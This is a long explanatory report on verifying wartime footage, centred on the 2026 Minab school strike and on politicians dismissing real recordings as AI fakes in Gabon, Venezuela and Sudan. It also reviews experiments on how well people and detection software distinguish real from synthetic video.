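| Leaders' main decision | None known to rest on the footage; Trump asked a general about it, on an unknown date before midday on 16 March |
| A government privately learns the truth | The United States could know at once from the ship; nobody has established when Iran learned that its missiles had missed |
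| First reliable public finding | 1 March, Central Command's denial and Lead Stories' match of one clip with a post from June 2025 |

There was no fire, so the verification time has to be measured from the first claim. It was less than two days, perhaps only a few hours, and the American disclosure delay cannot have been longer. Central Command had good reason to respond quickly, since the truth was good news for it and it could easily supply a video of the intact ship. A navy whose carrier really was on fire might have waited much longer to say so.

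## The Minab school strike, 2026: real footage and a president's denial

Central Command truthfully denied the carrier story within a day or so, but the evidence from Minab implicated the United States. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile destroyed much of a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. Within just over a week, open-source investigators showed that the missile was very probably American. US military investigators privately reached the same preliminary conclusion, but President Trump blamed Iran and later suggested that pictures of the evidence might be AI-generated.

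### The school and its dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys and girls on separate floors, although most news reports call it a girls' school. It stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

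The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. An AP reconstruction published four months later found that staff called parents to collect their children early after hearing that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closing. Many children were still waiting when the missile hit, and some parents who had come to pick them up died too.

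| Source of the count | When | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, through a Minab resident who spoke to AP | 28 February | At least 108 bodies |
| Iranian state media | 1 March and after | About 150, then 168 |
| Iranian officials, quoted by Reuters | March | 175 |
| Airwars | About the end of June | 157 to 168 |

Airwars has the best-supported count of the dead because it identified victims by name. After months of searching public sources, it had identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. Iran had not published a full list of names by then, so nobody could check the official total person by person.

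### From the first videos to the missile

The New York Times found that the first posts about the strikes appeared just after 11:30 a.m. Videos of the smoking school spread on Telegram and other platforms. Some X users said the footage was old and came from Pakistan, so investigators first had to show that the ruin was this school. That was easier because the school had posted dozens of photographs of its pupils and their activities online over the years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Bright murals covered the wall between the school and the base. By 7 March Human Rights Watch had verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath and rescue, according to its *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026).

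A satellite image showed the school intact at 10:23 a.m., according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), so the missile struck in the 70 minutes or so between that image and the first posts. The provincial governor said it struck at 10:45. Forensic Architecture, which later built a 3D model of the school from its own published photographs, put the start of the attack at about 11:20.

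Working out who had fired took longer. Accounts on X blamed a stray Iranian missile, a claim that Misbar's *Investigating Israeli Claims of an Iranian Missile Strike on Minab School* (2026) examined on 4 March. The extent of the damage made that unlikely. AP counted at least five struck buildings in the compound and Reuters counted the school and at least six others, more than a single failed missile would hit. Israel was a more plausible suspect, but its military said it knew of no Israeli operation in the area, and the allies had assigned southern Iran to American forces.

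Investigators still had no evidence about the weapon, which had limited what Bellingcat could conclude, its head of research, Carlos Gonzales, told PolitiFact. Then on 8 March, Mehr, an Iranian news agency close to the state, posted a seven-second video of a missile diving into a building. The missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis said in OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) that the missile looked consistent with a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, but that the poor picture made it hard to be certain. Bellingcat was the first to analyse the clip and identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Sky News geolocated the clip separately, according to Coast FM's *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026). The United States is the only country in the war that has Tomahawks.

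Mehr captioned the clip as the moment the school was struck, but the building in it is probably a clinic inside the old perimeter, and smoke is already rising from where the school stood. The clip shows that American missiles hit the compound that day, but not what hit the school. No published video shows the school strike clearly enough to identify the missile.

### Placing the camera

On 27 March Bellingcat published an analysis of two more videos, which Iran's foreign ministry had released. The wide video shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds. The other, sharper video shows three Tomahawks just before impact, with marks that someone in Iran had added to point them out.

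Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* explains how the team worked out where the wide video was filmed. The team matched buildings, trees and a water tower in the video to a satellite image. If two objects line up exactly in the video, a straight line drawn through them on the satellite image also passes through the camera. A line through a second pair of aligned objects crosses the first at the camera's position. The camera was most likely at an electricity substation southeast of the school, just over 2.5 km from the base.

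Each explosion then has its own line, drawn from the substation through the object the flash appears behind. The fourth explosion, 14 seconds into the video, lies on a line that passes the water tower and reaches the school about 200 metres beyond it. Over 2.5 km, a one-degree error in direction moves the line about 44 metres sideways, which still leaves it accurate enough to pick out a large building.

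Another damaged building stood about 100 metres from the school, between it and the tower. As with the light over Gaza, one camera could not show distance, so Bellingcat could not tell from this video which of the two buildings the fourth missile hit. Other footage suggested that a missile had hit the school at around that time. Forensic Architecture was more definite. Its assistant director of research, Samaneh Moafi, said in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* that the first missile landed 130 metres from the school and the fourth hit the school ten seconds later. In those ten seconds a nine-year-old boy ran from the yard to his classroom for safety, and he died there.

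### Reading the time from a shadow

Bellingcat worked out what time of day the videos were filmed from their shadows, using SunCalc, a website that shows the sun's position for any place and time. The calculation can be done by hand. Minab lies at 27.11° north and 57.08° east, and Iranian time is based on the sun's position at 52.5° east. The sun crosses each degree of longitude in four minutes, so it reaches its highest point in Minab 18.3 minutes earlier than at 52.5° east. At the end of February the sun also runs 12.5 minutes behind the clock. Solar noon in Minab on 28 February therefore fell at 12:00 − 18.3 + 12.5 minutes, or about 11:54.

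The sun moves 15° an hour around the Earth's axis. At 10:45, 69 minutes before solar noon, its angle from the noon position (H) was 17.3°. On that date it stood 7.9° south of the equator (its declination, δ). With the latitude written as φ, the angle A between a shadow and true north follows from

tan A = sin H / (cos H × sin φ − tan δ × cos φ)

Since δ is negative, the second term in the bracket adds to the first. At 10:45 the tangent is 0.297 / (0.435 + 0.124), or 0.532, so the shadow pointed 28° west of north. At 11:45 H was 2.3°, and the same calculation gives 4°, so the shadow turned 24° in that hour.

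| Clock time | Direction of a shadow | Length for a 10-metre tower |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | 33° west of north | 8.6 m |
| 10:45 | 28° west | 8.0 m |
| 11:15 | 17° west | 7.3 m |
| 11:30 | 10° west | 7.1 m |
| 11:45 | 4° west | 7.0 m |
| 13:30 | 37° east | 9.0 m |
| 13:45 | 41° east | 9.7 m |
| 14:30 | 53° east | 12.6 m |

Around noon, a shadow's direction is far more useful than its length for estimating the time. Between 10:45 and 11:45 the shadow of a 10-metre tower shrank by only a metre, and an investigator who also has to estimate the tower's height can easily be off by more than that. Measuring the 11:15 shadow a tenth too long would give a time of about 10:44, and measuring it a tenth too short would match no time that day, because even the noon shadow was longer. A 5° error in direction shifts the estimated time by about 12 minutes. Direction also shows whether it was morning or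 afternoon, which length can't do, since the tower's shadow was 8.0 metres long at both 10:45 and 13:03.

Bellingcat dated the wide video to between 10:30 and 11:30. It dated the Mehr clip, which shows the same explosion as the annotated video from another position, to between 13:30 and 14:30. The shadow moves 47° between those two periods, more than any plausible measurement error, so the compound was attacked at least twice that day. Shadows in a Telegram video of the school already smouldering date it to around the time of the wide video, which places the strike on the school in the morning. This corrected NPR's earlier story, which had described the Mehr clip as showing a strike shortly after the one on the school.

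The method could also test the time the governor gave. Shadows pointed 28° west of north at 10:45 and between 14° and 15° at 11:20. A careful measurement should detect that difference, but Bellingcat's published range is an hour wide and covers both times. Shadows cannot prove the date either, because the sun follows the same path in mid-October. Investigators needed the satellite image of the intact school to establish the date.

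### Why investigators could use Iran's footage

Iran was an interested party, and after Evin nobody could treat a clip's match to a map as proof that the clip was real. Iran had also cut off the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared punishment for talking to outsiders. AP found that this left the government in control of the story.

Investigators relied on the footage because they could compare it with other evidence. Satellite images taken after the attack showed damage to the buildings that the missiles strike in the annotated video. This supports the video but doesn't prove it is real, since a forger with a month to work could have copied the pattern of damage. Two consistent videos from different cameras are harder to fake. The Mehr clip and the annotated video show the same explosion from different places, so a forger would have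 had to make the missile and the smoke match in both.

The most persuasive support for the footage came from the US military, which it incriminated. Central Command had published a map of its first day of strikes that marked Minab, and had released footage of that day's Tomahawk launches. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the military's own inquiry pointed to American responsibility. NATO's finding about Przewodów was similarly embarrassing to the side that reached it.

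The annotated video would have failed a strict authentication test. Besides the marks, Bellingcat found pauses and what looked like two small glitches where some frames were out of order. Iran also chose what to release, and the annotated video leaves out the northern part of the base, where the school stood. The foreign ministry did not answer when Bellingcat asked whether a longer version existed. Genuine footage can mislead by omission, so Bellingcat limited its claims to what the frames showed.

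The missile fragments have a similar weakness. Iranian media published pictures of parts that they said came from the school. Bellingcat recognised Tomahawk parts, and The New York Times matched a contract number on one of them to a contract for the missile. No independent party could establish where the parts had been found, so they don't show that a Tomahawk hit the school.

### Satellite images and the delay on them

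Planet Labs, an American company that sells frequent satellite images of most of the world's land, delayed the release of new images of the region during the war. The delay did less harm at Minab than it might have elsewhere, because the attack came on the war's first day. By 7 March, Human Rights Watch had images of the damage showing small round holes in the roofs, a sign of guided weapons.

Old images mattered as much as new ones, and a delay on new pictures doesn't affect those already archived. Forensic Architecture used old images to show that the watchtower had gone by late 2015, that a football pitch had appeared by 2017, and that the walls were pink and blue by 2018. These images established that the building had plainly been a school for years.

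Delays in releasing satellite images affect any investigator who has to decide in the first days whether a strike happened. If a company withholds an image for longer than leaders are willing to wait, the image is useful only for later accountability. Companies have an understandable reason for delays, since fresh images can help an enemy aim its missiles. But the delays leave the public more dependent on governments that have their own satellites, including the one suspected of the Minab strike.

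### What American officials knew

Press reports disagree about when American officials knew, partly because the reports refer to different facts. An official told AP that the military had evidence "almost immediately" that the site had been hit, but that it took time to confirm the building was a school. Bloomberg reported on 18 September that officials knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, relayed that account in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). CNN's sources, whom The New Arab quotes, said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

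The three accounts can all be true. A commander can learn in minutes that a missile has reached its coordinates, in hours that the coordinates belong to the school in the news, and in days that an old database entry caused the error. All three accounts rest on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame onto another office. But all three date the discovery of American responsibility to the first half of March or earlier. On 5 March, two days before Trump blamed Iran, Reuters reported that military investigators thought American forces were likely responsible.

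The preliminary inquiry found that the military had used outdated targeting data, which appears to have caused the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform on that basis. AP's official said that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who prepared targets never learned of it. Bloomberg's sources also blamed cuts to the staff who protect civilians and too much reliance on AI in targeting.

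Forensic Architecture made a graver charge about the afternoon attack. Iranian news outlets reported from about 13:45 that a girls' school had been hit, while rescuers were still digging. Moafi said American forces therefore had ample opportunity to reconsider before they struck again. Bellingcat's shadow calculation places the afternoon clip between 13:30 and 14:30. A strike at 13:30 would have come before those news reports, though two hours after the first posts on social media, while a strike at 14:30 would have given commanders 45 minutes to act on the reports. The shadow turned about 12° between 13:45 and 14:30, so a more precise reading could help settle whether the strike came after the reports. That would show only that the news was available, and nobody has established whether anyone choosing targets saw it.

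### Blaming Iran, then blaming AI

On 7 March a reporter on Air Force One asked Trump whether the United States had bombed the school. He answered, "No, in my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran," according to FactCheck.org's *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran* (2026). The Mehr clip appeared the next day. Trump also said that Iran had Tomahawks, a claim PolitiFact called unproven in *Trump says Iran has Tomahawks*.

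Trump moved from blaming Iran to saying that nobody could know who was responsible. On 24 June he told reporters that missiles had been "flying all over the place" and that he had not read the Pentagon's report (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). On 15 July he told Fox News, "I don't know how anybody could say that we shot it" (DeCamp, 2026, *Trump Still Won't Admit the US Is Responsible*). The interviewer, Trey Yingst, mentioned pictures of apparent Tomahawk fragments and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake might explain the strike. Trump conceded that it might, then added that "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated".

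Trump's denial is a simple case of the liar's dividend. He could cast doubt on the images without naming a particular one or offering any sign of forgery. The fragments were easy to dispute because Iran had published the pictures and nobody outside Iran had seen the parts being collected. But even if every fragment picture were fake, the videos from two positions, the satellite images and the military's own preliminary finding would remain as evidence. By his own account, Trump had telephoned a general about the burning carrier, and the generals could have told him about the school strike too.

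The OECD's monitor of AI incidents then listed the remark in an entry titled *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* (2026). The entry's AI-written summary raises concern about AI content spreading misinformation, though the entry acknowledges that the involvement of AI was speculative. A reader who sees only the title could still think that pictures of the school might have been forged.

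People did spread misinformation about Minab, as they did about much of the war. Israeli accounts and accounts run by supporters of Iran's former monarchy shared photographs as proof that an Iranian missile had failed and hit the school, but the photographs came from Zanjan, a northwestern city more than 1,000 km away. Others circulated an admission of guilt falsely attributed to the Revolutionary Guard. Pro-Iran groups made viral videos that showed the dead children as animated Lego figures, which were clearly not real footage.

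Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, shared a picture of excavators preparing about a hundred small graves in Minab. AI systems that people asked to verify the picture wrongly attributed it to other disasters, which added to doubts about it until fact-checkers confirmed that it was real.

### The unpublished report

The Pentagon upgraded its inquiry in March but acknowledged no preliminary findings. On 13 July senators demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Three days later CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that the file had sat with a military command for months and that leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. AP had been told that investigators had finished much of their work and that Central Command was reviewing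 it. The command may have completed its own part while nobody examined the intelligence failure that would explain the mistake.

In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the report had been nearly finished for months. On 9 November Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, cited the strike in an article of impeachment against Hegseth, and the Pentagon still said its investigation was continuing. The Pentagon is not known to have published the report by early December.

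On 18 September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. This finding is compatible with the outdated-data explanation, since a crew can aim precisely at a building that its database misidentifies.

| | The Minab strike (Iranian time) |
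|---|---|
| Event | 28 February 2026, about 11:20: a missile hits the school |
| First public claim | Just after 11:30, posts on social media |
| Leaders' main decision | None known to rest on the footage; American forces hit the compound again that afternoon |
| A government privately learns the truth | Within hours, according to Bloomberg's sources; 11 March at the latest |
| First reliable public finding | 8–9 March for the Tomahawk; 27 March for the two attacks |

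It took days to verify that a missile had hit a school, and eight or nine to identify the probable attacker. Neither finding came in time to affect the afternoon attack, and they could hardly have kept Iran out of a war that was already under way. Araghchi promised on the day of the strike that the killing would not "go unanswered".

The disclosure delay is much longer. By 5 December 2026 it had reached 280 days from the strike, or 269 days from 11 March, the latest date by which investigators had reached their preliminary finding. Whether officials knew within minutes or days therefore matters for judging the afternoon attack but hardly changes the disclosure delay. Iran took three days to admit shooting down the airliner in 2020, and India took two to admit losing control of its missile in 2022. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted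 responsibility in less than a month.

Leaks reduced the practical effect of the delay, because newspapers reported the military's view within five days. But a leak doesn't commit a government to anything, and Trump could go on contradicting his own investigators for months. The false denial also made the government's other statements harder to judge. In the first eight days of the war, the United States issued a true denial about the carrier and a false one about the school, and outsiders had no quick way to tell from the words alone which to believe.

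## Real footage dismissed as fake: Gabon, Venezuela and Sudan

Well before Trump suggested that pictures of the Minab missile fragments might be AI-generated, people in other countries had questioned unwelcome recordings in the same way. Opposition politicians in Gabon doubted a video of their president, Venezuela's government doubted a video of an attack on Venezuelan citizens, and a politician in Sudan dismissed a real recording of his voice as fake.

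### Why the accusation is cheap

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. It usually benefits people incriminated by a recording, but a government that does not want to respond to an attack can also gain by doubting that the attack took place.

It is easy to dismiss real footage as fake. In early September 2025 a video showed someone throwing objects out of a White House window. A spokesperson confirmed to Time magazine that it was real, but Trump contradicted his staff almost immediately. He added that he should blame AI if "something happens really bad", according to Gizmodo's *Venezuela Claims Trump’s Video of Strike Against Suspected Drug Smugglers Is AI*.

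Refuting the accusation takes much longer because no single piece of evidence proves a clip genuine. Finding an older copy can be enough to expose a false clip, but detection software can report only that it found no signs of manipulation.

In principle, the accusation that a video is fake should change few minds, because guilty people make it almost as readily as innocent ones. Suppose a government would call 95% of the fabricated videos of its crimes fake, and 70% of the genuine ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.36 (95/70), so someone who saw a 20% chance that a video was fake should raise that estimate to about 25%. People who already want the video to be fake raise their estimates much further.

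### Gabon: a real video of a sick man

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, fell ill abroad in October 2018 and did not appear in public for months. His government released a few photographs and a silent video, and in December the vice-president announced that he had suffered a stroke. Bongo then gave his customary New Year's address on video. His critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual rate, and thought his speech sounded different. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against him for president, said Bongo's eyes moved out of step with his jaw and called the video a deepfake.

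Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) cites experts who did not settle whether the video was fake. Hany Farid said that "something doesn't look right" but would not give a verdict. Deeptrace Labs, a detection company, believed the video was not a deepfake but could not be certain. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who thought the government was hiding Bongo's condition, still believed that the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the differences. If he was right, the stiff face and odd speech were not evidence of forgery, because they were as likely in a genuine video as in a forged one.

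Later accounts played down this uncertainty. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, states that forensic tests confirmed the video's authenticity and that widespread belief that it was an AI fake had triggered a coup attempt. The first claim is too strong. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* reports only that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be a deepfake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

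The second claim fits badly with what the soldiers said. On 7 January 2019 a small group of junior officers seized the national broadcaster. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's "ability to carry out the responsibilities of his office", as DW reported. He was complaining that a real recording showed a man too ill to govern. The officers also called the country's institutions illegitimate, and African Arguments' *Gabon’s coup may be over, but its many crises are not* (2019) linked the attempt to a political crisis that worried far more people than a few soldiers. The government arrested Obiang and said it had the situation under control.

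The video therefore contributed to the coup attempt, but the deepfake theory probably contributed little. Gabon's government had done more to create the doubt than fake video had. Under the constitution, a finding that the president was unfit would have made the president of the Senate interim leader and forced an election within 60 days, so Bongo's party had a motive to hide his condition. Proving that the recording was authentic would not have shown whether he could do the job.

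### Venezuela: the minister and the chatbot

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a speedboat from Venezuela in the Caribbean. Trump posted an overhead video of the boat exploding and said that the strike had killed 11 members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, who were carrying drugs. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, replied the same day that the video was AI-generated.

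His evidence was an answer he had apparently copied from Gemini, Google's chatbot. It called AI generation "highly likely" because the explosion looked almost like a cartoon and the water looked unnatural. It also listed the "UNCLASSIFIED" marking on the picture as a common feature of AI videos, although the US military routinely puts that marking on footage it releases.

Reuters ran the video through a manipulation detection tool, which found no evidence of tampering. In the report, which Airwars archived, Reuters called this an initial check and said it would keep reviewing the footage. Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity expert, told Guardian Media in Trinidad that somebody could pass a real video through an AI tool and a detector would then flag it as AI-generated. He said nobody could give a definite answer without the original file.

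The Venezuelan government had dismissed the video as an animation, but local journalists established the more important fact, that men had died, without relying on it. Relatives and neighbours in the coastal town of San Juan de Unare confirmed to El Pitazo, an independent Venezuelan news outlet, that 11 men had died, eight from the town and three from nearby villages. By 4 September the Colombian broadcaster Noticias Caracol was relaying these findings in a report that Airwars also archived. The families had meanwhile posted names, photographs and tributes on TikTok.

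Interior minister Diosdado Cabello was still calling the incident "fake news" on 4 September. A week later he reversed himself, as Latin Times (2025) reported. "They openly confessed to killing 11 people," he said on state television, according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*. He called the strike murder and said none of the dead were gang members or traffickers. Murder was the stronger accusation, but Venezuela could not make it while maintaining that nobody had been killed.

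The AI claim does not seem to have affected what either government did next. On 4 September two Venezuelan F-16 fighters flew over an American destroyer, according to a Reuters report quoted by Lead Stories. On 6 September President Nicolás Maduro wrote to Trump offering talks and complaining of "media noise and fake news". Marine Link's *Video of Third Boat Strike Released, Maduro's Offer to Talk Revealed* (2025) includes the text of the letter. By 11 September Maduro had announced deployments at 284 "battlefront" locations, and Washington had ordered ten F-35 fighters to Puerto Rico. Trump announced a second deadly strike on 15 September and another on 19 September.

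The denial may have given Maduro a few more days. A leader who says an attack never happened does not have to avenge it, and he offered talks while his ministers were still denying the strike. But the F-16 flight came in the same period, and no source shows that he planned the denial for this purpose. Factional politics may be as good an explanation. Caracas Chronicles' *Anti-Narcotics Mission So Far* (2025) described Cabello as the government's hard-liner and Maduro as the one looking for a deal. If the denial did delay further American action, the delay was short, since American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) reported that AI-generated photographs of the capture spread before any official picture of him in custody.

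The video Trump posted did mislead people, but through editing rather than the AI generation that Ñáñez alleged. Two men survived the first explosion and clung to the wreck for about 45 minutes before a second strike killed them, according to The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025). On 4 December, 93 days after the strike, an admiral showed senior lawmakers a longer and much clearer recording in closed sessions. People who had seen it told The New York Times, in an article that Airwars archived, that the survivors climbed onto the overturned hull and waved at something overhead. A Pentagon officer later said in a briefing that some of the dead may have been victims of human trafficking, according to The Intercept (2026). In September, the argument about AI diverted attention from the useful question of what the Americans had cut from the video.

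### Why people shouldn't ask a chatbot

Grok, X's chatbot, also gave a wrong answer when users asked about the same video. One reply suggested that the video was AI-generated, citing "stylized explosions and unnatural water effects", and wrongly stated that the Defense Department had not released it. The reply also cited Venezuelan officials' claim that the video was fake, which Ñáñez had based on another chatbot's answer.

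A general chatbot gives a plausible description of what a fake might look like, and almost any grainy, compressed combat video fits that description. During the Iran war, chatbots likewise misidentified the genuine picture of the graves at Minab. Tuquero makes one exception, for Gemini, which can check whether an image carries Google's SynthID watermark. That test is narrow, and finding no watermark does not show that an image is real.

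### Sudan: a disowned voice and a rumoured death

Since April 2023 Sudan's army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) compares how the Sudanese public reacted to a real deepfake and to a false accusation of one. Most false material in the war is text or footage taken out of context, and AI fakes are still few.

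In mid-2023 someone leaked a recording in which Mubarak Ardol, a politician, and others disparaged Sudan's 2018 revolution and some of its leading figures. Ardol posted a joint statement with another of the speakers, saying that their opponents had made the recording with AI. Investigators found it authentic. In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould posted an audio clip on X in which al-Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that the clip was AI-generated.

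Mohamed classified about a hundred of the most-liked replies to each post:

| | Ardol's claim that a real recording was AI | Gould's post of an AI-generated recording |
|---|---|---|
| Replies analysed | 105 | 106 |
| Distrusted the post | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| Trusted the post | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| Most common reason for distrust | AI could not have made the recording (35.2% of reasons) | Distrust of the person posting (37%) |

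In both cases most people reached the right answer, but often for reasons that would not help them judge later recordings. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrusting Gould's post concerned AI. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what al-Burhan had supposedly said. Ardol's critics pointed to overlapping voices and inside jokes that they thought no software could produce in 2023. That argument was reasonable then, but it weakens as voice generators improve.

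Mohamed warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures. Nobody asked the commenters whether they trusted the recording, so Mohamed inferred their beliefs from what they wrote. People who comment may be more political than people who only read, and X may have shown the posts mainly to people likely to react in a certain way. Because there was only one post of each kind, Ardol's poor reputation could also explain the difference between the columns.

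There is stronger evidence of harm from the rumour that Hemedti had died. Early in the war, supporters of the army said he was dead and videos of him were AI-generated. Detection tests contradicted the claim about the videos. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour, and of the 378 who had since seen a video of him, 52.6% thought it was real. The rest disbelieved it or were not sure. In this case the accusation weakened trust in video, and many of the people who spread it seem to have believed it. A third of all those surveyed said the news of his death had made them happy.

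### What happens when politicians cry fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran the best test of whether the tactic works, in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a true story about insensitive or embarrassing remarks by one of four politicians, two from each party and none still in office. Some saw no response from the politician, while others saw a response, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake news or a deepfake. One version of the response stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

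When the story appeared as text, the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations in the first version and 0.21 in the second, a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable.

When participants watched the remarks on video, the claim had no detectable effect in three of four tests. In the other test, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then the share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen to 8%, from 22% in early 2021, but the midterm elections had also just taken place, and either could explain the change.

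Some of the benefit of calling a true story fake may have nothing to do with AI. The tactic won more support than silence or an apology, but the researchers concluded only that it was at least as effective as a plain denial. They found mixed evidence that it made people stop believing the story. A further experiment found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

The result for video is now the least secure part of the work. In November 2022 hardly anyone could produce a realistic video by typing a description. Google released Veo 3, which can do this, two and a half years later. Participants probably trusted video because they thought it hard to fake. In their May 2024 summary, Schiff and colleagues described deepfake claims against video as currently weak. The later Hemedti survey suggests that such claims can work against video, but it had no control group, and its subject was an enemy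 commander whom many respondents wanted dead. Repeating the video experiment with today's generators would be a much better test.

### Restraint or cover

| | Gabon | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 31 December 2018: Bongo's address | 2 September 2025: the strike on the boat |
| First public claim of fakery | Date unclear; March 2019 at the latest | 2 September |
| Leaders' main decision | 7 January 2019: officers attempt a coup | 4–11 September: the F-16 flight, the offer of talks and the deployments |
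| A government privately learns the truth | Gabon's government knew from the start | The United States knew at once; nobody has established when Venezuela did |
| First reliable public finding | None that proves the video authentic | 4 September at the latest, from relatives and neighbours |

Doubt about a video could in theory restrain leaders, because a government that is unsure whether an attack happened has a reason to wait. None of these cases shows that happening. The officers in Gabon acted while doubts about their president were at their height. Washington knew it had struck the boat, and Caracas moved aircraft and troops while its ministers were still denying the strike. The governments involved usually have better evidence than a video, so doubt about the video has more effect on the public and on foreign governments that must decide whom to believe.

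For those audiences, doubt mostly provides cover, though sometimes not much. Ardol persuaded almost nobody, and testimony from one small town undid Venezuela's denial in nine days. Calling real footage fake is more likely to work where nobody can reach the witnesses, or where people badly want the denial to be true. It can also protect the denier's opponent. If the world had believed Ñáñez, nobody would have had reason to ask whether the United States had killed 11 people unlawfully.

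## Experiments on viewers, detection software and military planners

In recent experiments, viewers did only somewhat better than chance at telling real footage from synthetic, and detection software often did worse. Calling a real video fake would achieve little if people could tell the difference by looking. A test on NATO planners in late 2025 produced a more alarming result, but the published account comes from a company that sells detection software.

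### What viewers recognise

When half the clips in a test are fake, a viewer who guesses and a viewer who calls every clip real will both be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of fakes that viewers recognised and the share of real clips they wrongly called fake.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with then-new generators (Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney). Participants judged 62.5% of clips correctly, and they mistook real clips for fakes almost as often as they mistook fakes for real ones. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The least accurate quarter got 45% right but had expected 59%, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right but had expected 64%. Luck must explain some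 of these gaps, because each person judged only 18 clips.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production distinguished real clips from AI-generated ones with 60% accuracy. The viewers recognised 79% of the AI clips animated from a still image but only 43% of those generated from a written description. The researchers used Veo 3 for the written descriptions and LTX Video for the still images, so the difference may be due more to the models than to the method. Viewers also mistook about half of the real landscape clips for AI-generated ones.

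Neither study focused on war. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) started from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. They gave the first frame of each clip, with a description, to nine video generators. The maker of the Evin clip probably used an old photograph of the gate in a similar way. Twenty reviewers then judged real and generated clips in random order and could also answer "uncertain". They recognised as generated 76% of the clips from OmniWeaving, an open model, but only 45% from Kling and 41% from Seedance 2.0, both commercial.

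These averages overstate how well viewers detect fakes in practice, because a forger can generate dozens of clips and post only the most convincing. Of about 16,000 generated clips, 633 fooled all five reviewers who saw them.

Expertise in AI did not seem to help people spot fake video. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge whether 22 clips were real or fake, after degrading the clips to mimic repeated reposting. The students were right 55% of the time and the specialists 52%. Calling every clip fake would also have scored 55%, because 12 of the 22 were fake.

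| Study | Fakes recognised | Real clips called fake | Likelihood ratio of the verdict "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 62% | 37% | 1.7 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | 60% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | 45% | 33% | 1.3 |

A viewer's opinion that a clip looks fake is therefore weak evidence. Even the highest ratio in the table, 2.6, raises a 20% chance that the clip is fake only to about 40%. All four tests used silent clips without context. Professional verifiers do not work that way, so the results apply more to the public, or to a minister who glances at a clip on a phone.

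Ordinary faults in a genuine recording can also make it less believable. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments in which American adults watched an educational video about viruses. They published the study in March 2026 but collected the data in 2023, so their fakes came from face and voice models that are now old.

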